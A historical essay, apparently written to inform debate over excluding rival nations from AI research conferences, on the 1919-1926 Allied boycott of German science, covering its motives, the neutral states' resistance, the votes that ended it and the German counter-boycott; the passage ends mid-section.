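# What the interwar boycott of German science implies for excluding nations from AI research conferences

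## What was the boycott of German science, and why did the Allies impose it?

In 2026, a dispute over NeurIPS, one of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) conferences, made it a practical question whether such conferences should shut out researchers from a rival state. Scientists faced a similar question after the First World War. From 1919 to 1926, the academies of the victorious countries kept scientists from Germany and its wartime allies out of the new international scientific bodies and most international congresses. Historians call this the boycott of German science.

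An AI research venue is a conference, workshop or journal where researchers review, publish and discuss AI work, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Besides learning about results, researchers can pick up safety norms there, which are shared expectations about how developers should test, report on, release or restrain AI systems. Experts from different states may also reach a shared risk understanding, meaning that they agree on which AI dangers are real, how likely they are and how to measure them. A government could well want to keep results from a rival and still hope that the rival's engineers absorb the norms, but exclusion threatens to cut off both.

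### Science before 1914

The boycott broke up a system of international scientific cooperation that had been working fairly well. In 1899 the leading academies of science founded the International Association of Academies to start joint projects and make exchange between countries easier. On the eve of the First World War it had 19 member academies from 14 countries (Fauque, 2019, *Reorganizing chemistry after World War I*). The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, coordinated a catalogue of nearly every scientific paper in the world, with tables of contents in English, German, French and Italian. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, according to *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), an economic study of how the war and the boycott affected research.

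When the Allies, the winning side in the First World War, boycotted German science, they cut themselves off from the strongest scientific country in the world. German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, against about 20 per cent for Britain and 15 per cent for France. Germany sent 174 mathematicians to the 1908 international congress in Rome, nearly twice as many as France and fewer only than the Italian hosts. At the first Solvay Conference, a small, select physics meeting in 1911, nine of the 24 participants came from the countries that would become the Central Powers, the losing side in the war (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria).

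That strength had already caused resentment. According to MacLeod's *Der wissenschaftliche Internationalismus in der Krise*, a history of the Allied academies in wartime, Germans dominated both the voting and the language of business in the International Association. The British still backed the Association warmly, while the French tolerated it.

### The Manifesto of the 93 and the gas war

On 1 August 1914 the Cambridge physicist J. J. Thomson was the first to sign a letter to *The Times* urging the British government not to fight Germany, which the signatories regarded as a leader in the arts and sciences. Within weeks the German army had invaded neutral Belgium, killed civilians and destroyed the university library at Leuven (Louvain in French).

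Foreign newspapers covered it extensively, and on 4 October 1914 a group of 93 prominent German scholars and artists published a reply addressed "To the Civilized World!". It soon became notorious as the Manifesto of the 93. Reinbothe (2010), in *Languages and Politics of International Scientific Communication in Central Eastern Europe*, traces it to the German Naval Office and the Foreign Ministry, which arranged it as propaganda. *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three* (1914), which its English-language editors attribute to the classicist Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, consists mainly of six denials, each opening with "It is not true". The signatories denied that Germany had caused the war or wrongfully violated Belgian neutrality. They denied that German soldiers had harmed the life or property of any Belgian except in desperate self-defence, and they blamed the shelling of Leuven on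 its inhabitants. They also denied breaches of international law and rejected any distinction between German militarism and German culture, writing that "The German army and the German people are one and the same."

Max Planck, Wilhelm Röntgen, Emil Fischer, Felix Klein and Fritz Haber signed the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three. Iaria and colleagues count 14 Nobel laureates in science among the signatories. A second declaration followed twelve days later, endorsed by some 3,000 university teachers. In the extract reproduced in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, they claim that the whole culture of Europe depends on a victory for German "militarism".

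The Manifesto shocked foreign scholars who knew its signatories. About 120 British academics replied on 21 October in a letter, also in the University of Stuttgart collection, that is more sad than angry. They professed deep admiration for German scholarship, described their ties of comradeship and affection, and concluded that Germany had revealed itself as "the common enemy of Europe". Baranov (2024), in *'Manifesto of the Ninety-Three' 1914*, judges that the Manifesto had the opposite effect to the one its sponsors wanted and became the grounds for expelling German intellectuals from the international academic community.

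German opinion was less uniform than the Manifesto suggested. David Hilbert, Germany's most eminent mathematician, and Albert Einstein both refused to sign it, according to a history of the mathematicians' congresses (University of Seville, 2018). Planck signed, but he led the Berlin academy as it repeatedly put off reprisals against French colleagues. In July 1915 the German academies voted to postpone all such measures until after the war.

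Another charge against German scientists was their work on poison gas. The German army first used it in April 1915, and Haber led the scientific unit behind it. His team included Otto Hahn, James Franck, Gustav Hertz and other past or future Nobel laureates. The Allies soon followed. The Paris academy set up a commission on toxic gases and enlisted 13 laboratories. Victor Grignard, who already had a Nobel Prize, ran the French unit, and the American unit recruited James Conant, later president of Harvard. Since both sides had developed gas weapons, gas was an awkward charge for one to bring against the other. In September 1917 George Ellery Hale, the American astronomer who would do most to design the post-war system, made the narrower charge that German scientists had helped to *begin* gas attacks and had then pressed their government to resume unrestricted submarine warfare. The strength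 of the gas charge depends on how much worse one thinks it is to start gas warfare than to join in.

### From expelling signatories to excluding nations

The first penalties targeted individuals. In March 1915 the Paris academy met in secret and voted 22 to 15 for the principle of expelling its German members who had signed the Manifesto. It then voted 19 to 4 to expel the four signatories: Klein, Fischer, the anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer and the chemist Adolf von Baeyer. The Royal Society expelled nobody and kept its own four signatories and 13 other German members throughout the war. The Göttingen academy expelled Arthur Schuster, the Frankfurt-born secretary of the Royal Society.

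A general exclusion took longer to arrange. Fauque follows the correspondence from late 1916, when Gaston Darboux of the Paris academy wrote to Schuster about how to organise international science after the war. Darboux died soon afterwards, and his successor, the mathematician Émile Picard, took the matter up with Schuster and Hale in July 1917. Hale wanted each country to form a national research council on the American model, with an international council above them, while Picard wanted to exclude the Germans. On 30 September 1918 the Paris academy resolved that international associations should exclude all "enemy states" and that new associations should replace the old ones.

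Thirty-three delegates of the Allied academies took up this resolution in London from 9 to 11 October 1918, a month before the armistice, and their decisions followed the French paper closely. They also declared that Allied scientists could not resume personal relations with their enemies "until the Central Powers can be readmitted into the concert of ...". The Northern Advocate's *Scientists' Repudiation* (1918), a news cable in a New Zealand paper, soon reported more bluntly that the academies would shun their enemies until the latter renounced an "atrocious policy of murders and outrages".

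After the armistice, 46 delegates from ten nations met in Paris in late November 1918 and turned their planning committee into the International Research Council (IRC). More than 200 scientists from twelve Allied countries attended its founding assembly in Brussels in July 1919. They approved statutes meant to stay unchanged for twelve years. They also approved the first unions, international bodies under the IRC that each covered one field: astronomy, geodesy and geophysics, and chemistry.

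The exclusion clause in the IRC's statutes also kept countries out of the unions, because only IRC members could join them. A country joined the IRC through its academy, research council or a similar national body. The founders required each union to enforce the exclusion, and the unions ran or sponsored most of what counted as official international science. In *Vorausgeschickt*, Schroeder-Gudehus lists what the unions had to withhold from scientists of the Central Powers: membership, guest lectures, places at international congresses, publication in journals, subscriptions to and exchange of journals, and any role in the central institutes that kept shared data. Practice was looser than the rules, and the Harvard library, for example, went on receiving German journals, though months late.

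The ban applied to individual scientists as well as academies, as Navarro stresses in *International scientific institutions between war and peace*, a history of the physics union. Organisers with no obligation to the IRC also excluded Germans. Doctors, for instance, kept them out of congresses on surgery, ophthalmology and tuberculosis, according to *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013). Every international conference held in 1919 barred Germans.

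The founders also replaced pre-war bodies that could have given excluded scientists a refuge. The new astronomical union replaced an international society founded in Heidelberg in 1863, and the union for geodesy and geophysics replaced associations founded in Berlin in 1886 and Strasbourg in 1903. French and English became the official languages. German, until then one of the three main languages of science, had no official standing, and according to Fox's *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*, the new bodies forbade its use at congresses.

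The twelve founding nations included France, Belgium, Britain, Italy, the United States and Japan, and Poland, Romania and Serbia had already sent delegates to Paris. Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire were excluded. On the last day in Brussels, the assembly voted unanimously to invite more countries. *International de Recherches Council* (1928), the International Research Council's annotated printing of the statutes, lists them as China, Siam, Czechoslovakia, Argentina, Chile, Denmark, Spain, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of these had been neutral in the war. Finland was not invited until 1925.

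Before any neutral country could vote, the French and Belgian delegates had secured a rule in the statutes that admitting a new country required a three-quarters majority of the members. A bloc of just over a quarter could therefore keep Germany out for as long as it held together. Neutrals that disliked the exclusion had to join on those terms or stay away. Most joined, and they soon became the ban's most persistent critics.

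### Why they did it

Allied scientists gave several reasons for the boycott, and historians rank them differently. Reinbothe puts the fear of German dominance first, while Fauque begins with Leuven, the Manifesto and gas warfare. The ranking matters for judging the result, because the boycott could have succeeded at punishing German scientists and failed completely at displacing them, or the reverse.

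The academies were most open about wanting to punish German science. According to Schroeder-Gudehus, they held that only exclusion could restore the ethics and mutual respect that its leading representatives had abandoned, and the Manifesto gave them convenient proof. In 1920, Picard said that relations might one day resume, but only after enough time and "sincere repentance", and he left that judgment to a later generation. Following the Belgian Cardinal Mercier, he added that to forgive certain crimes is to become an accomplice in them. Picard had lost his father in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and at least one child to the First World War.

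If the Allies wanted repentance, the boycott succeeded to the extent that it caused signatories to retract publicly or German academies to disown the Manifesto. Most signatories whom a pacifist lawyer questioned in 1920 refused to retract. The Allies had made repentance harder than necessary, because neither the October declaration nor Picard's speech specified what an individual scientist could do to be readmitted. If the Allies wanted retribution for its own sake, the boycott only had to deprive German scientists of something they valued, which depended on their wanting to come back.

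The British and American papers also show a more personal motive. People did not want to sit in a room with men who denied what had happened. The Royal Society's *Notes on the Conference on International Organisations*, written before the Franco-British talks, listed as the first problem whether the two sides could meet in person at all. In a May 1918 memorandum, the Royal Society (1918) accepted that any gathering dependent on socializing would be out of the question for some time. Hale did not want to humiliate German scientists or remove them from the American academy, but he did not expect cordial relations to resume soon with men whose methods had killed their colleagues' friends and relatives.

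A boycott meant to spare Allied scientists from meeting people they could not bear to meet required nothing of the Germans. It worked if the Allied scientists could get on with international work without them, and the reason for it ended when the feeling faded. The Royal Society's *Note about International Scientific Societies after the War* (1918) sketched a rough timetable, in which a new system would begin with Allies and neutrals and admit the Central Powers later, in peacetime. Some in Britain wanted less exclusion than that. The British Academy's *Canon Sanday on 'International scholarship after the war', May 1918* recounts that Sanday, a theologian, argued that the world could not do without the German scholarly mind and that boycotting it was "out of the question".

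There is strong evidence that the Allies also meant to break German dominance. Picard wrote to Hale in July 1917 that for the Germans science was a means of domination, and that the doors must stay firmly shut against their intellectual invasion. The chemist William Ramsay had called for "restrictions of the Teutons" after the war as early as October 1914, before any gas attack could have prompted him. When Allied chemists met in Paris in April 1919, one of their aims was to create, if possible, a bibliographic periodical independent of the German ones everyone had relied on. The ban on the German language also suggests this motive. It is hard to see how making a Dutch or Czech scientist speak French could punish anybody for Leuven, but it makes good sense as a way to move the centre of science westward. MacLeod also identifies an American interest. Hale regarded the war as the greatest chance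 yet to advance research in the United States, and MacLeod reads the order he helped to design as one in which English would be the language and America would eventually lead.

For anyone who wanted to end Germany's dominance in science, the boycott would succeed if Allied-led unions and Allied journals and languages replaced the German ones and kept their position after the Germans returned. Repentance was irrelevant to this aim, because a contrite Germany would have been just as dominant. Letting the Germans return quickly would have defeated the purpose.

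The evidence for security is the most uneven of any motive, and it is clearest for the new states on Germany's eastern borders. A delegate of the Polish academy was in Paris in November 1918 when the Allies settled on the boycott, and Reinbothe names protection against German ambitions as an important reason for Polish and Czechoslovak scientists to join the Allied project. Both countries had taken in German minorities along with territory that Germany and Austria-Hungary had lost, and both expected Germany to want it back. They also stood to gain from joining. Czechoslovakia built a national research council on the American model, and the director of the Krakow observatory, whose research suffered from a lack of modern instruments, offered the observatory's cooperation to the new astronomical union in 1919.

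Belgium's fear is harder to separate from its anger at what it had suffered. The German army had occupied the country and turned the Belgian academy's building into a hospital. In February 1919 the academy expelled all eleven of its German members, five of whom had signed the Manifesto, one of them already dead. It kept its Austrian and Hungarian members. Sparing them is consistent with fear of Germany, but equally with anger at it, and the members had debated the question under the heading of "moral hygiene". To the extent that the motive was security, the boycott had to leave Germany less able to use its science for war, or its neighbours better able to resist it, and keeping professors out of congresses could affect either only indirectly.

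None of these motives alone explains the clause the founders wrote. If the Manifesto had been the only reason, the Allies could have excluded just its signatories, as the Paris academy had done in 1915. Instead they excluded by nation, which shut out Hilbert and Einstein, who had refused to sign, as well as Hungarians and Bulgarians whose compatriots had threatened no one's scientific standing. Two Americans, the astronomer W. W. Campbell and Russell Chittenden of Yale, supplied the argument meant to justify excluding whole nations. They reasoned that because the German state appointed its professors, the professors were in effect members of the government, and working with them meant working with the government. This argument is weak because it makes a scientist's own conduct irrelevant, which removes any hope of changing that conduct by threatening exclusion. The signatories of 1914 had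 themselves invited the argument by declaring army and people to be one.

Schuster saw the difficulty at the time. He argued that admission should not depend on geopolitics and that the new organisation should take politics out of science. He lost, although he served as the IRC's general secretary until 1928. Picard presided over its executive until 1931. The exclusion was thus a bargain between people who expected it to end as the bitterness of the war faded and people who saw no reason for it ever to end, and under the three-quarters rule the second group could keep it in place.

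## How did the boycott weaken and end?

The three-quarters rule let a minority of countries keep Germany out of the IRC, but the IRC could not force scientists to attend congresses or national societies to pay for them. The boycott therefore weakened years before it formally ended. Organisers began inviting Germans again, neutral countries lobbied against the exclusion from inside the IRC, and some well-known Allied scientists refused to go to meetings that Germans could not attend. By 1925 most of the delegations voting in the IRC wanted to drop the exclusion, but they fell short of the three-quarters majority they needed.

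### How many congresses barred Germans

The best figures come from Karl Kerkhof, who in 1940 published the share of international congresses that had barred German scientists. Iaria and colleagues report his figures alongside their own count of delegates at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the largest mathematics meeting.

| Period | Congresses that barred Germans | German delegation at the mathematicians' congress |
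|---|---|---|
| 1912 | before the boycott | 70 (Cambridge) |
| 1919 | all | no congress |
| 1920 | about 85 per cent | 0 (Strasbourg) |
| 1921 and 1922 | about 60 per cent | no congress |
| 1924 and 1925 | about 50 per cent | 0 (Toronto, 1924) |
| After 1926 | under 15 per cent | 106 (Bologna, 1928) |

The exclusion had already fallen by half before the IRC changed its statutes. The number of congresses also grew from fewer than 20 in 1919 to 110 in 1926, so the number open to Germans rose more steeply than the percentages alone show. Kerkhof was a German writing in wartime and had reason to make the Allied ban look severe, which makes the decline he reports easier to believe.

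His figures give all large congresses equal weight, which is their weakness. In 1924, Germans were still excluded from the mathematicians' congress and from the Solvay Conferences in physics. A German mathematician in 1925 could probably have attended half the congresses on the calendar, but not the most important one in mathematics.

The delegate counts are also less exact than they look. MacTutor's *1924 ICM*, a page in a history of mathematics archive, lists 444 full members present in Toronto, 82 corresponding members who did not come, and 100 relatives. These add up to 626, the total of the national delegations that Iaria and colleagues report for Toronto. Their figures for other years may also include relatives and absentees, but this would not change the two zeros.

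### Neutrals inside the IRC

Joining the IRC had given the neutrals a vote and the option of leaving. Somsen, in *Committing to internationalism*, names four Dutch scientists who worked energetically to reconcile the two camps: the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, the chemist Ernst Cohen, the biologist F. A. F. C. Went and the astronomer Willem de Sitter. Lorentz never belonged to the IRC's leadership, but he repeatedly urged it to end the ban, according to the Einstein Papers, the scholarly edition of Einstein's writings and letters. Cohen became president of the international chemistry union in 1925, a year before German chemists were eligible to join. Fox describes him as serving the union loyally while working to relax the rule it had to enforce.

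In September 1925 the physicist Niels Bohr and his brother Harald, a mathematician, told an official of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American funder of research, that the Scandinavian countries would most likely leave the IRC if the boycott continued. The official was surprised at how heated they were. *Opposition to the Boycott of German Mathematics in the Early 1920s* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2011) quotes their reason: "scientifically, the Germans are as important to us as any nation".

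This was a serious threat because the ban depended on the neutrals. Schroeder-Gudehus notes that scientists largely obeyed the exclusion rules in the early 1920s, partly because the founding academies had quickly signed up the neutral ones. If the Danes, Swedes and Dutch had left, Germany would have had willing partners for rival congresses, and the IRC would have become an Allied organization.

Meanwhile, private contacts were recovering without official permission. In March 1922 the Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler, who edited the journal *Acta Mathematica*, asked Edmund Landau of Göttingen to write an obituary of the French mathematician Camille Jordan, hoping it would help revive international relations. Landau declined, partly because he did not know Jordan's work well enough. He also told Mittag-Leffler that relations had long since recovered with the leading mathematicians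 of England, America, Poland and Italy, and with everybody else except the French. He had sent his papers to French colleagues throughout the war, and only one had thanked him.

Landau's letter suggests that by 1922 the boycott was doing little to stop a leading German mathematician from corresponding with most of his foreign peers, although he could not meet them at the official congress. The letter is weaker evidence about German scientists in general, because Landau had unusually many friends abroad. Siegmund-Schultze also thinks Landau was too generous in claiming that Germans had never rejected an individual "enemy" scholar.

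Siegmund-Schultze argues that the self-righteous tone of a few opponents of the ban helped to prolong it. He counts the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, whose sympathy for Germany came from his aversion to French nationalism, among those who resisted reconciliation.

### The congress that Americans would not pay for

The mathematicians' congresses show most clearly how the exclusion became a burden on the organisers who had to work around it. The 1916 congress had been planned for Stockholm, but the war intervened, and the first congress after the war met in Strasbourg in 1920. Germany had held Strasbourg from 1871 until 1918, so the political message of meeting there was obvious. Of the 257 people on the delegation lists, 112 were French. Landau called it the scandalous "international" congress. The Danish mathematician Niels Erik Nørlund attended, and according to Mittag-Leffler he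 went to get the title changed from a congress of *the* mathematicians to a congress of mathematicians. The congress agreed, but Picard kept using the old title, and it also appeared in the proceedings.

At Strasbourg two American delegates, Leonard Dickson and Luther Eisenhart, offered to hold the next congress in New York without asking the American Mathematical Society. When the society realised that the rules would shut out Germans, Austrians, Hungarians, Bulgarians and Turks, it refused to fund the congress. But if the Germans had been admitted, the French would have stayed away, according to the Fields Institute's *Fields Brings the 1924 ICM to Toronto*.

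The New York plan collapsed in 1922. The Canadian mathematician John Charles Fields offered Toronto instead, to the Americans' relief. Toronto had to apply the same exclusion, and MacTutor's *The International Mathematical Union* records that many opponents of the union threatened not to come.

Several carried out the threat. G. H. Hardy, the leading English pure mathematician, had already written in September 1921 that he was "in no circumstances prepared to take part" in a congress that shut out particular countries, whether for good reasons or bad. He wrote this from Jena, where he had just attended the annual meeting of the German mathematicians. Oswald Veblen, one of the best-known American mathematicians, refused to go to Toronto for the same reason. The Harvard mathematicians seem to have done the same. Edwin Bidwell Wilson, an applied mathematician at Harvard's School of Public Health,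 wrote to Fields that every mathematician at Harvard had stayed away. Fields answered that the most eminent of them, George Birkhoff, had been on a lecture tour in California. Birkhoff had indeed been on tour, though this may also have been a convenient excuse.

Wilson thought the number of Americans who stayed away was probably not large, and the American delegation was the biggest at the congress. It could go ahead without Hardy and Veblen, but its claim to represent world mathematics was weaker, and the people who attended were also unhappy about that.

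Wilson's account of the American mathematicians' mood is more convincing because he openly disliked Germans. In December 1924 he wrote to Picard about an informal meeting in Toronto of about a dozen leading American mathematicians. Only one was ready to admit the Germans regardless of whether the French left. Everyone else who spoke wanted both nations at the congresses, so that the other participants could associate with each as they pleased. Wilson himself preferred the French if he had to choose, but he told Picard that one-sided congresses might be worse than none, and that the IRC was "possibly, though not surely, a bad thing" for future cooperation. He thought the Germans would inevitably return and that the IRC could only hasten or delay this.

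Before leaving Toronto, the delegates passed a resolution calling for an end to the ban, mainly on the initiative of the American Mathematical Society's representatives. Almost immediately, the plan to hold the 1928 congress in Belgium was withdrawn, and Italy offered Bologna instead. The president of the mathematicians' union, Salvatore Pincherle, opened the Bologna congress to every nationality. The host city eight years earlier had been picked to exclude the Germans, but Bologna made a special effort to include them, and they sent the largest foreign delegation.

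### Einstein and the Solvay Conferences

The Solvay Conferences in Brussels invited physicists individually, so their organisers could make exceptions to the boycott. Einstein was the only German they invited in 1921, but he went on a fund-raising tour for the Zionist movement instead.

Einstein meant to attend the next conference, in April 1924. The Einstein Papers' *Calendar of Abstracts* notes that in July 1923 Lorentz, the organiser, sent him the programme and reminded him of his intention. A month later Einstein changed his mind, because the Munich physicist Arnold Sommerfeld had persuaded him that it would be wrong to go while his German colleagues could not. He wrote to Lorentz on 16 August that this was a difficult letter for him, and that although he could be stubborn, he had to admit Sommerfeld was right. According to the Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 16*, he asked Lorentz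 not to send a formal invitation, because refusing one publicly might hurt reconciliation.

Lorentz's reply, also in the Einstein Papers, shows how exclusion can work without a rule. He wrote that, strictly speaking, the conference did not exclude Germans, since its statutes did not mention excluding them. He described the door as ajar and hoped to open it, but said this would not be possible in the next few years. He asked Einstein to remember that the institute was in Belgium and that its founder, Ernest Solvay, had suffered badly in the war.

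Lorentz opposed the boycott more persistently than almost anyone, yet he ran a conference that observed it. He had little choice if he wanted to keep the Solvay Conference going in Brussels. Einstein was the easiest German to invite because he had refused to sign the Manifesto of the 93. Once he declined to be the exception, the organisers had no other acceptable German to invite, and the 1924 meeting took place without any participants from the former Central Powers.

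On 6 April 1926, almost three months before the IRC lifted its ban, Lorentz invited Einstein to report at the next Solvay conference and to join the institute's scientific committee. Five of the 30 participants in 1927 came from the former Central Powers. Two more, Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger, held or were taking up posts in Germany, though the count that Iaria and colleagues use lists them as neutrals. The conference, probably the most famous in the history of science, was about quantum mechanics, which German physicists had done much to create while they were barred from such meetings.

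### The votes of 1922, 1925 and 1926

The IRC's general assembly met every three years. In July 1922 the neutrals proposed inviting scientists from the former Central Powers to join, but the Allied majority rejected the proposal. According to the IRC, the same assembly voted on 26 July to invite Egypt, Peru and Morocco.

The assembly of July 1925 was much closer. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands moved to end the boycott. Reinbothe, working from the printed proceedings, lists how the delegations voted:

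- For ending it: Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, the United States, Great Britain and Ireland, Italy, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and South Africa.
- Against: France, Belgium, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Egypt and Morocco.
- Abstaining: Spain.

Siegmund-Schultze writes that the assembly kept the exclusion by a narrow margin, although ten of the seventeen delegations wanted to end it and six did not. Ending it required a three-quarters majority. With one vote for each delegation, that meant thirteen of the seventeen, or more if absent members counted. Ten was 59 per cent, which would also have fallen short of a two-thirds majority.

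France did not need to pack the assembly to block the motion, because the votes of France, Belgium, Poland and Czechoslovakia were enough. The other two of the six votes against came from Egypt and Morocco, which the IRC had invited just three years earlier, and Morocco was a French protectorate. Without these two countries, the motion would have had ten votes out of fifteen, still short of the three quarters it needed.

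The important change in 1925 was that five former Allies, the United States, Britain, Italy, Japan and South Africa, voted with the neutrals, whom an Allied majority had turned down in 1922. Fox finds the shift in American opinion as early as 1923, when William Noyes, an influential figure in the American Chemical Society, was expressing a widely held view that German chemists should return.

Less than a year later, in June 1926, the IRC held an extraordinary assembly in Brussels instead of waiting for the next regular one. The delegates unanimously repealed the exclusion clause, according to the Einstein Papers. On 29 June they invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to join.

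### Scientists or Locarno?

The Locarno treaties came between the two votes. In October 1925 Germany accepted its western borders with France and Belgium, and Britain and Italy agreed to guarantee them. This opened the way to Franco-German reconciliation and to German membership of the League of Nations. Fox concludes that Locarno left the IRC "no choice" but to review its statutes. Schroeder-Gudehus gives more of the credit to the neutral academies and mentions the pressure of the Locarno period second.

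The 1925 vote count supports Fox's account of the formal repeal. The reformers needed three more votes, which France, Belgium and Morocco would have supplied, and Locarno was an agreement with the French and Belgian governments, whose scientists had held out longest. Years of lobbying by Lorentz and others had not moved Picard. Siegmund-Schultze writes that political pressure on men like him to accept reconciliation finally reached a critical point. The Scandinavian threat to leave came in the same autumn and must have helped, but it is hard to believe that it would have produced a unanimous vote by itself, because Poland and Czechoslovakia had more reason to fear Germany than to fear losing Denmark.

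The Locarno treaties don't easily explain why Poland and Czechoslovakia did not vote against the change. The treaties guaranteed Germany's western borders but not its eastern ones, so Polish and Czechoslovak scientists had little new reason to feel safe. Most likely, they saw no use in voting against the change because they could no longer block it once France had given way.

Germany's entry into the League explains less about why the boycott ended, because Germany joined only in September 1926, more than two months after the IRC had invited it. The prospect of its joining certainly mattered, and the revised IRC rules made any League member eligible. But the IRC had kept excluding Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary after they joined the League, the first two in 1920 and Hungary in 1922.

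Scientists deserve most of the credit for the boycott's decline in practice. The share of congresses that barred Germans had dropped from all of them to about half by 1924, before Locarno. The decline did not simply follow diplomatic relations. The share was lower in 1924 than in 1922, even though French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in January 1923, in the decade's worst crisis between the three countries. Each year, more organisers seem to have decided that their congress was not worth holding without Germans.

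There were exceptions, mostly where the hosts had their own quarrel with Germany. An anthropologists' congress in Prague in 1924 banned German and Austrian scholars along with the German language, and the German ambassador blamed the Czechs. Many attendees spoke German much better than the French they had to use.

The scientists' campaign and the treaties also influenced each other. Locarno renewed Einstein's hopes for European reconciliation, according to the *Introduction to Volume 15* (2018) of his papers, and he kept trying to end the boycott. In January 1926 the League's committee on intellectual cooperation, on which Einstein sat, made Lorentz its chairman. By the time the politicians wanted a settlement, Lorentz and his allies had already won over every major scientific power in the IRC except France. If Locarno had come in 1922, a French change of mind might not have been enough to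 end the boycott.

The IRC's invitation reached the German academies in the summer of 1926, and they turned it down.

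## Did exclusion change what German scientists thought and did?

The Allied academies held that leading German scientists had betrayed the ethics of their profession by vouching for their army's conduct in Belgium, and that only exclusion could restore those ethics. This makes the boycott the closest historical test of whether exclusion can spread a norm. The results were poor. Many signatories of the Manifesto of the 93 came to regret signing it, but the reasons they gave had nothing to do with the boycott. The German academies, which had been fairly restrained during the war, organised a counter-boycott and kept it up after the Allies had abandoned theirs.

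### What the signatories told Hans Wehberg

In 1920 Hans Wehberg, a pacifist and international lawyer, asked the surviving signatories whether they still stood by the Manifesto, and published the results as a book the same year. Newspapers abroad picked up the story from Berlin cables. The American editorial *Tragic Mistake* and *The Kultur Manifesto* (1920), a short item in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, both give full counts.

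| | *Tragic Mistake* | Wanganui Chronicle |
|---|---|---|
| Had died | 15 | 18 |
| Expressed regret or recanted | 39 | 48 |
| Stood by the Manifesto | 16 | 16 |
| Did not reply | 23 | 17 |
| Total | 93 | 99 |

The New Zealand figures add up to more than 93, so at least one of them is wrong. If 48 is a misprint for 42, the total is exactly 93. Both reports give 16 as the number of men who stood firm. According to the American figures, about seven in ten of those who replied expressed regret, or exactly half of the signatories still alive.

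The newspaper counts don't support Reinbothe's claim, which cites Wehberg's book, that most of the signatories refused to change their minds. Even if every man who failed to reply is counted as refusing, the living signatories split 39 to 39. Wehberg himself thought that most signatories had regretted the Manifesto once the first excitement of the war passed, and that many stayed silent out of false pride. But he was campaigning against the Manifesto, which gave him a reason to find regret.

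The signatories differed in what they regretted. The economist Lujo Brentano said that he had agreed by telegraph to lend his name and bitterly regretted it when he saw the text. In an interview, part of which survives in *Echo of a Famous Manifesto*, he explained that he was in Florence in September 1914, angry at what the Italian papers were printing about German soldiers, when a colleague in Berlin wired to ask for his signature. He asked to see the text first but was told that it could not be telegraphed. Several others also said they had signed without seeing the Manifesto. The playwright Herbert Eulenberg wrote that the signatories had believed Germany was the victim of an underhand attack, which explains why he signed but hardly concedes anything about Belgium. One of the 16 who stood firm had reread the Manifesto sentence by sentence and found nothing he could not sign again.

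A man who regrets signing something he hadn't read has learned to be more careful, but he hasn't necessarily accepted what the Allies wanted him to. Others told Wehberg that their eyes had been opened, which is closer to a change of mind. But Wehberg asked them only about a year after the IRC's founding assembly, when the boycott had barely begun, and if he was right about when the regret set in, it came before the boycott.

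The survey is also a poor guide to what scientists thought, because most of the 93 were not scientists and exclusion from chemistry congresses had no bearing on their work. MacLeod counts 17 artists, 12 theologians and nine poets among them, along with jurists, historians, musicians and a theatre manager. Subtracting everyone he lists outside medicine and the natural sciences leaves about 22. The men whom *Tragic Mistake* names on either side include a conductor, a composer, two historians and an archaeologist, but no natural scientist.

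### Landau, Einstein and their colleagues

Private letters are better evidence of what scientists thought. Edmund Landau, a Göttingen mathematician, was a liberal and a patriot. He wrote that his "dignity" had forced him to stop sending his books and papers to French colleagues who ignored them, at about the time the Allies founded the IRC and held the Strasbourg congress. In 1922 he told a Swedish colleague that relations had recovered with everyone but the French. By then he saw France as the isolated country. He thought the Germans had done their part, and he hoped that the French would regain contact with the scientific world.

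Landau took exclusion as an insult and answered with one of his own. He did not mention Belgium or the Manifesto, and if the boycott was meant to make him reflect on either, it failed. He might have been easy to reach, since he was not hostile to the Allies. In 1925, at the opening of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, he spoke of the English mathematicians Hardy and Littlewood as his friends and praised Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin, the Belgian who had been the first president of the union that excluded Germans.

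Einstein was much harder on his colleagues. He complained that German academics were "still caught in petty prestige politics", according to the Einstein Papers, and called reconciliation the great task of his generation. In April 1926 he criticised their prevailing view, which was against working with the IRC. Nationalists sneered at him as the "sole 'German' scientist" at the meetings of the League of Nations committee on intellectual cooperation. Georg Nicolai, a pacifist who had tried with Einstein in 1914 to publish an answer to the Manifesto, faced worse. The Einstein Papers' *In Support of Georg Nicolai* (1920) records that nationalist students rioted until he could no longer lecture, and in January 1920 Einstein and other Berlin academics had to defend him. A German scientist who publicly agreed with the Allies about the war thus took a risk at home, and the boycott still excluded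 him.

### The counter-boycott

On 3 and 4 October 1919, within ten weeks of the IRC's founding assembly, delegates from the academies of Berlin, Göttingen, Heidelberg, Leipzig, Munich and Vienna met in Berlin. The six academies formed a cartel, an alliance that agreed on common positions and spoke for German and Austrian science. Grau's *Die Preußische Akademie und die Wiederanknüpfung internationaler Wissenschaftskontakte nach 1918*, a history based on the academies' archives, shows that the organisers were worried about what their own colleagues might do. In July the classicist Hermann Diels, one of the Berlin academy's secretaries, had proposed a central office to vet approaches from abroad and requests from German scholars. In August the academy warned Vienna that if the cartel was delayed, individuals would take steps that nobody could reverse. By September, offers of contact had arrived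 from Britain and the United States.

The delegates resolved unanimously to resume relations if foreign scholars wanted them on fully reciprocal terms. Until then, they advised German universities, museums, libraries, archives and individual researchers to observe "the greatest reserve" towards the former enemy countries, and to refuse requests from them for information, publications or material unless the person or institution asking had proved willing to deal with Germans as equals. The Allied unions withheld similar things from Germans, but an individual German could do nothing to escape the IRC's ban, whereas a British chemist could meet the German condition on his own.

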